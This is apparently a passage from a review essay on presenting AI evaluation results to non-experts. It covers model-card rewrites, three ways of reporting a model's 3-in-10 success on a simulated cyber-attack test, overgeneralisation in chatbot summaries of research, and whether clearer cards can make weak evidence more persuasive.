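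Brooks and colleagues illustrate this by rewriting part of Meta's model card for Llama 3.1. Meta describes the model as an "auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". Brooks and colleagues instead explain that it finds relationships between pieces of text and uses them to predict the next words. Their version is much easier to read, but it would fit nearly any language model, so it doesn't help an official choose between them.

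The rewrite also changes what the card claims. Meta's passage says that the training data came from publicly available sources. The plain version says that the model trained on data from the internet, without "any manual monitoring by humans during the training process". Nothing in the quoted passage supports the claim about monitoring. A policymaker could easily read it as Meta admitting carelessness, when the people simplifying the card added it.

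Their other example is a better argument for the proposal. A widely downloaded image model used a public dataset that turned out to contain child abuse material, and its card said a filter would "strongly reduce" the chance of seeing harmful content. Brooks and colleagues report that in a check of 3,000 image-and-caption pairs, the filter correctly tagged only four of the 12 harmful ones. An official would have learned much more from a plain sentence with those numbers than from the word "strongly". With only 12 harmful cases, though, the result is compatible with a true detection rate between about 14 and 61 percent.

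Brooks and colleagues report no trial with policymakers. The section on international competitors could also cause problems, because it asks which country's model is "more advanced and by how much". The evaluations of DeepSeek show that the answer can differ between cybersecurity and general knowledge, so officials could easily read too much into a single figure.

### One result in three forms

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack. The table gives three honest ways to report this result, which show how much the wording matters.

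| Form | Text | Wrong inference it blocks | Wrong inference it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare score | "The Last Ones: 30%" | The model succeeds every time | A rival that scores 40% is clearly better |
| Score with interval and set-up | "3 of 10 attempts completed (95% interval 11 to 60%); 32 steps; simulated network; no active defenders" | A rival that scores 40% is clearly better | For readers who skip the technical terms, the model can break into any company |
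| Plain sentence with a stated limit | "In three of ten tries, the model completed an attack on a simulated company that nobody was defending. The test does not show whether it would succeed against a defended one." | The model can break into any company | The success rate is exactly three in ten |

The last two columns are untested predictions about readers. They suggest that the second and third forms serve different purposes, and that a writer with room for both should use both.

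All three forms leave one more mistake open. Someone could regard 30 percent as a failing mark and feel reassured, although an attacker can try again. If the true rate were 30 percent and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Even if the model's true success rate were 11 percent, the bottom of the interval, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries would be about 44 percent. A fuller summary could read: "In three of ten tries, the model completed an attack on a simulated company that nobody was defending. With so few tries, its true success rate could be from about one in ten to six in ten, and an attacker could keep trying. The test does not show whether the model would succeed against a defended company."

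Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people who struggle with numbers understand risks better as frequencies, such as "3 out of 10", than as percentages. Absolute rates also work better for them than relative ones, which supports giving the underlying chance next to a claim that a system makes a danger "32 times greater". They also cite a study that redesigned the confusion matrix, a table that counts a model's correct answers, false alarms and misses. Non-experts understood the table better when its labels referred to the actual situation and a flow chart showed them where to start reading. The study measured comprehension, which is a better sign of whether readers reach correct conclusions than speed or preference is.

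### When a chatbot writes the summary

A journalist with only an hour to cover a 200-page system card can ask a chatbot to summarize it. The system card is already a summary, and the chatbot's version can leave out the same details that a hurried reporter would.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for summaries whose conclusions were broader than the originals. Small changes in grammar can broaden a conclusion. For example, "Pip refused 97 of the 100 requests" describes how an invented chatbot did on one test. "Pip refuses harmful requests" is a general claim, and "schools can rely on Pip" is advice.

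Most of the models made broader claims than the original texts, even when asked to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones (95 percent interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The abstract describes that last result as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. If people overgeneralised in 20 percent of their summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean the models did so in about 55 percent, less than three times as often.

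The models in this test are out of date, so its rates should not be applied to current chatbots. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in the test, so later releases can't be assumed to fix the problem. The test used scientific texts, which differ from system cards in ways that could matter. A system card mixes results with a company's own judgements, and it is far longer than a journal article, so a summary has to leave out much more.

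Readers can protect themselves by asking a chatbot to find the passages that give a test's number of trials, set-up and limits, rather than asking it for a verdict. They can then check those passages in the card. This takes longer than reading a five-line summary but much less time than reading 200 pages.

In Evaluation Cards, a language model drafts many of the benchmark descriptions from papers and online records, and the system then checks the drafts for factual consistency. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't cover completeness. An accurate description can therefore pass even if it leaves out the test's most important weakness. Comparing the description with its source sentence by sentence would not reveal the omission, because every sentence would be true.

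### Clear cards and weak evidence

A clearer card could also make weak evidence more persuasive. Suppose the accuracy figure for the face-recognition checkout in the Impact Assessment Card study came from a test on 20 of the company's own staff. A compliance expert with the card would still probably write a better-organised email than one with the full report. The ethics committee would then receive a well-argued email that relied on a poor test and might not mention how small the test was.

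Some evidence supports this worry. Downloads rose after Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to models that had not otherwise changed, though some new users may have had a good reason to download a model because its card showed that it suited their purpose. In the experiments on AI labels, the longer label produced more trust than the short one, though it added no evidence.

By contrast, Bracamonte's short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy, and the clearest display in the experiment on biased models also lowered trust. Clarity seems to reduce trust when it exposes a fault, so a card that plainly describes a system's weak testing could also reduce trust in that system.

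Erlei and colleagues' simulated market offers stronger evidence, because each decision had a right answer and even imperfect accuracy figures helped people choose. A low figure always ruled a system out, so people could use it without doing arithmetic. A card could copy this by putting any disqualifying result at the top.

Erlei and colleagues conclude more broadly that designers should aim for information people can act on, not for completeness. They note that people who had only accuracy figures, in a market where three in ten systems were weak, did as well as people who had full information in a market where nine in ten were weak. This comparison shows that good information can make up for a bad market. It doesn't show that partial information is as useful as full information, because the group with only accuracy figures had a much better market to choose from.

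None of these studies tested the objection directly, which would require keeping the format the same while varying the strength of the evidence behind it. The nearest result comes from accounting. Less-informed readers in Low and Boo's study could not tell a limited check from a more thorough one, even though the limited report explained the difference.
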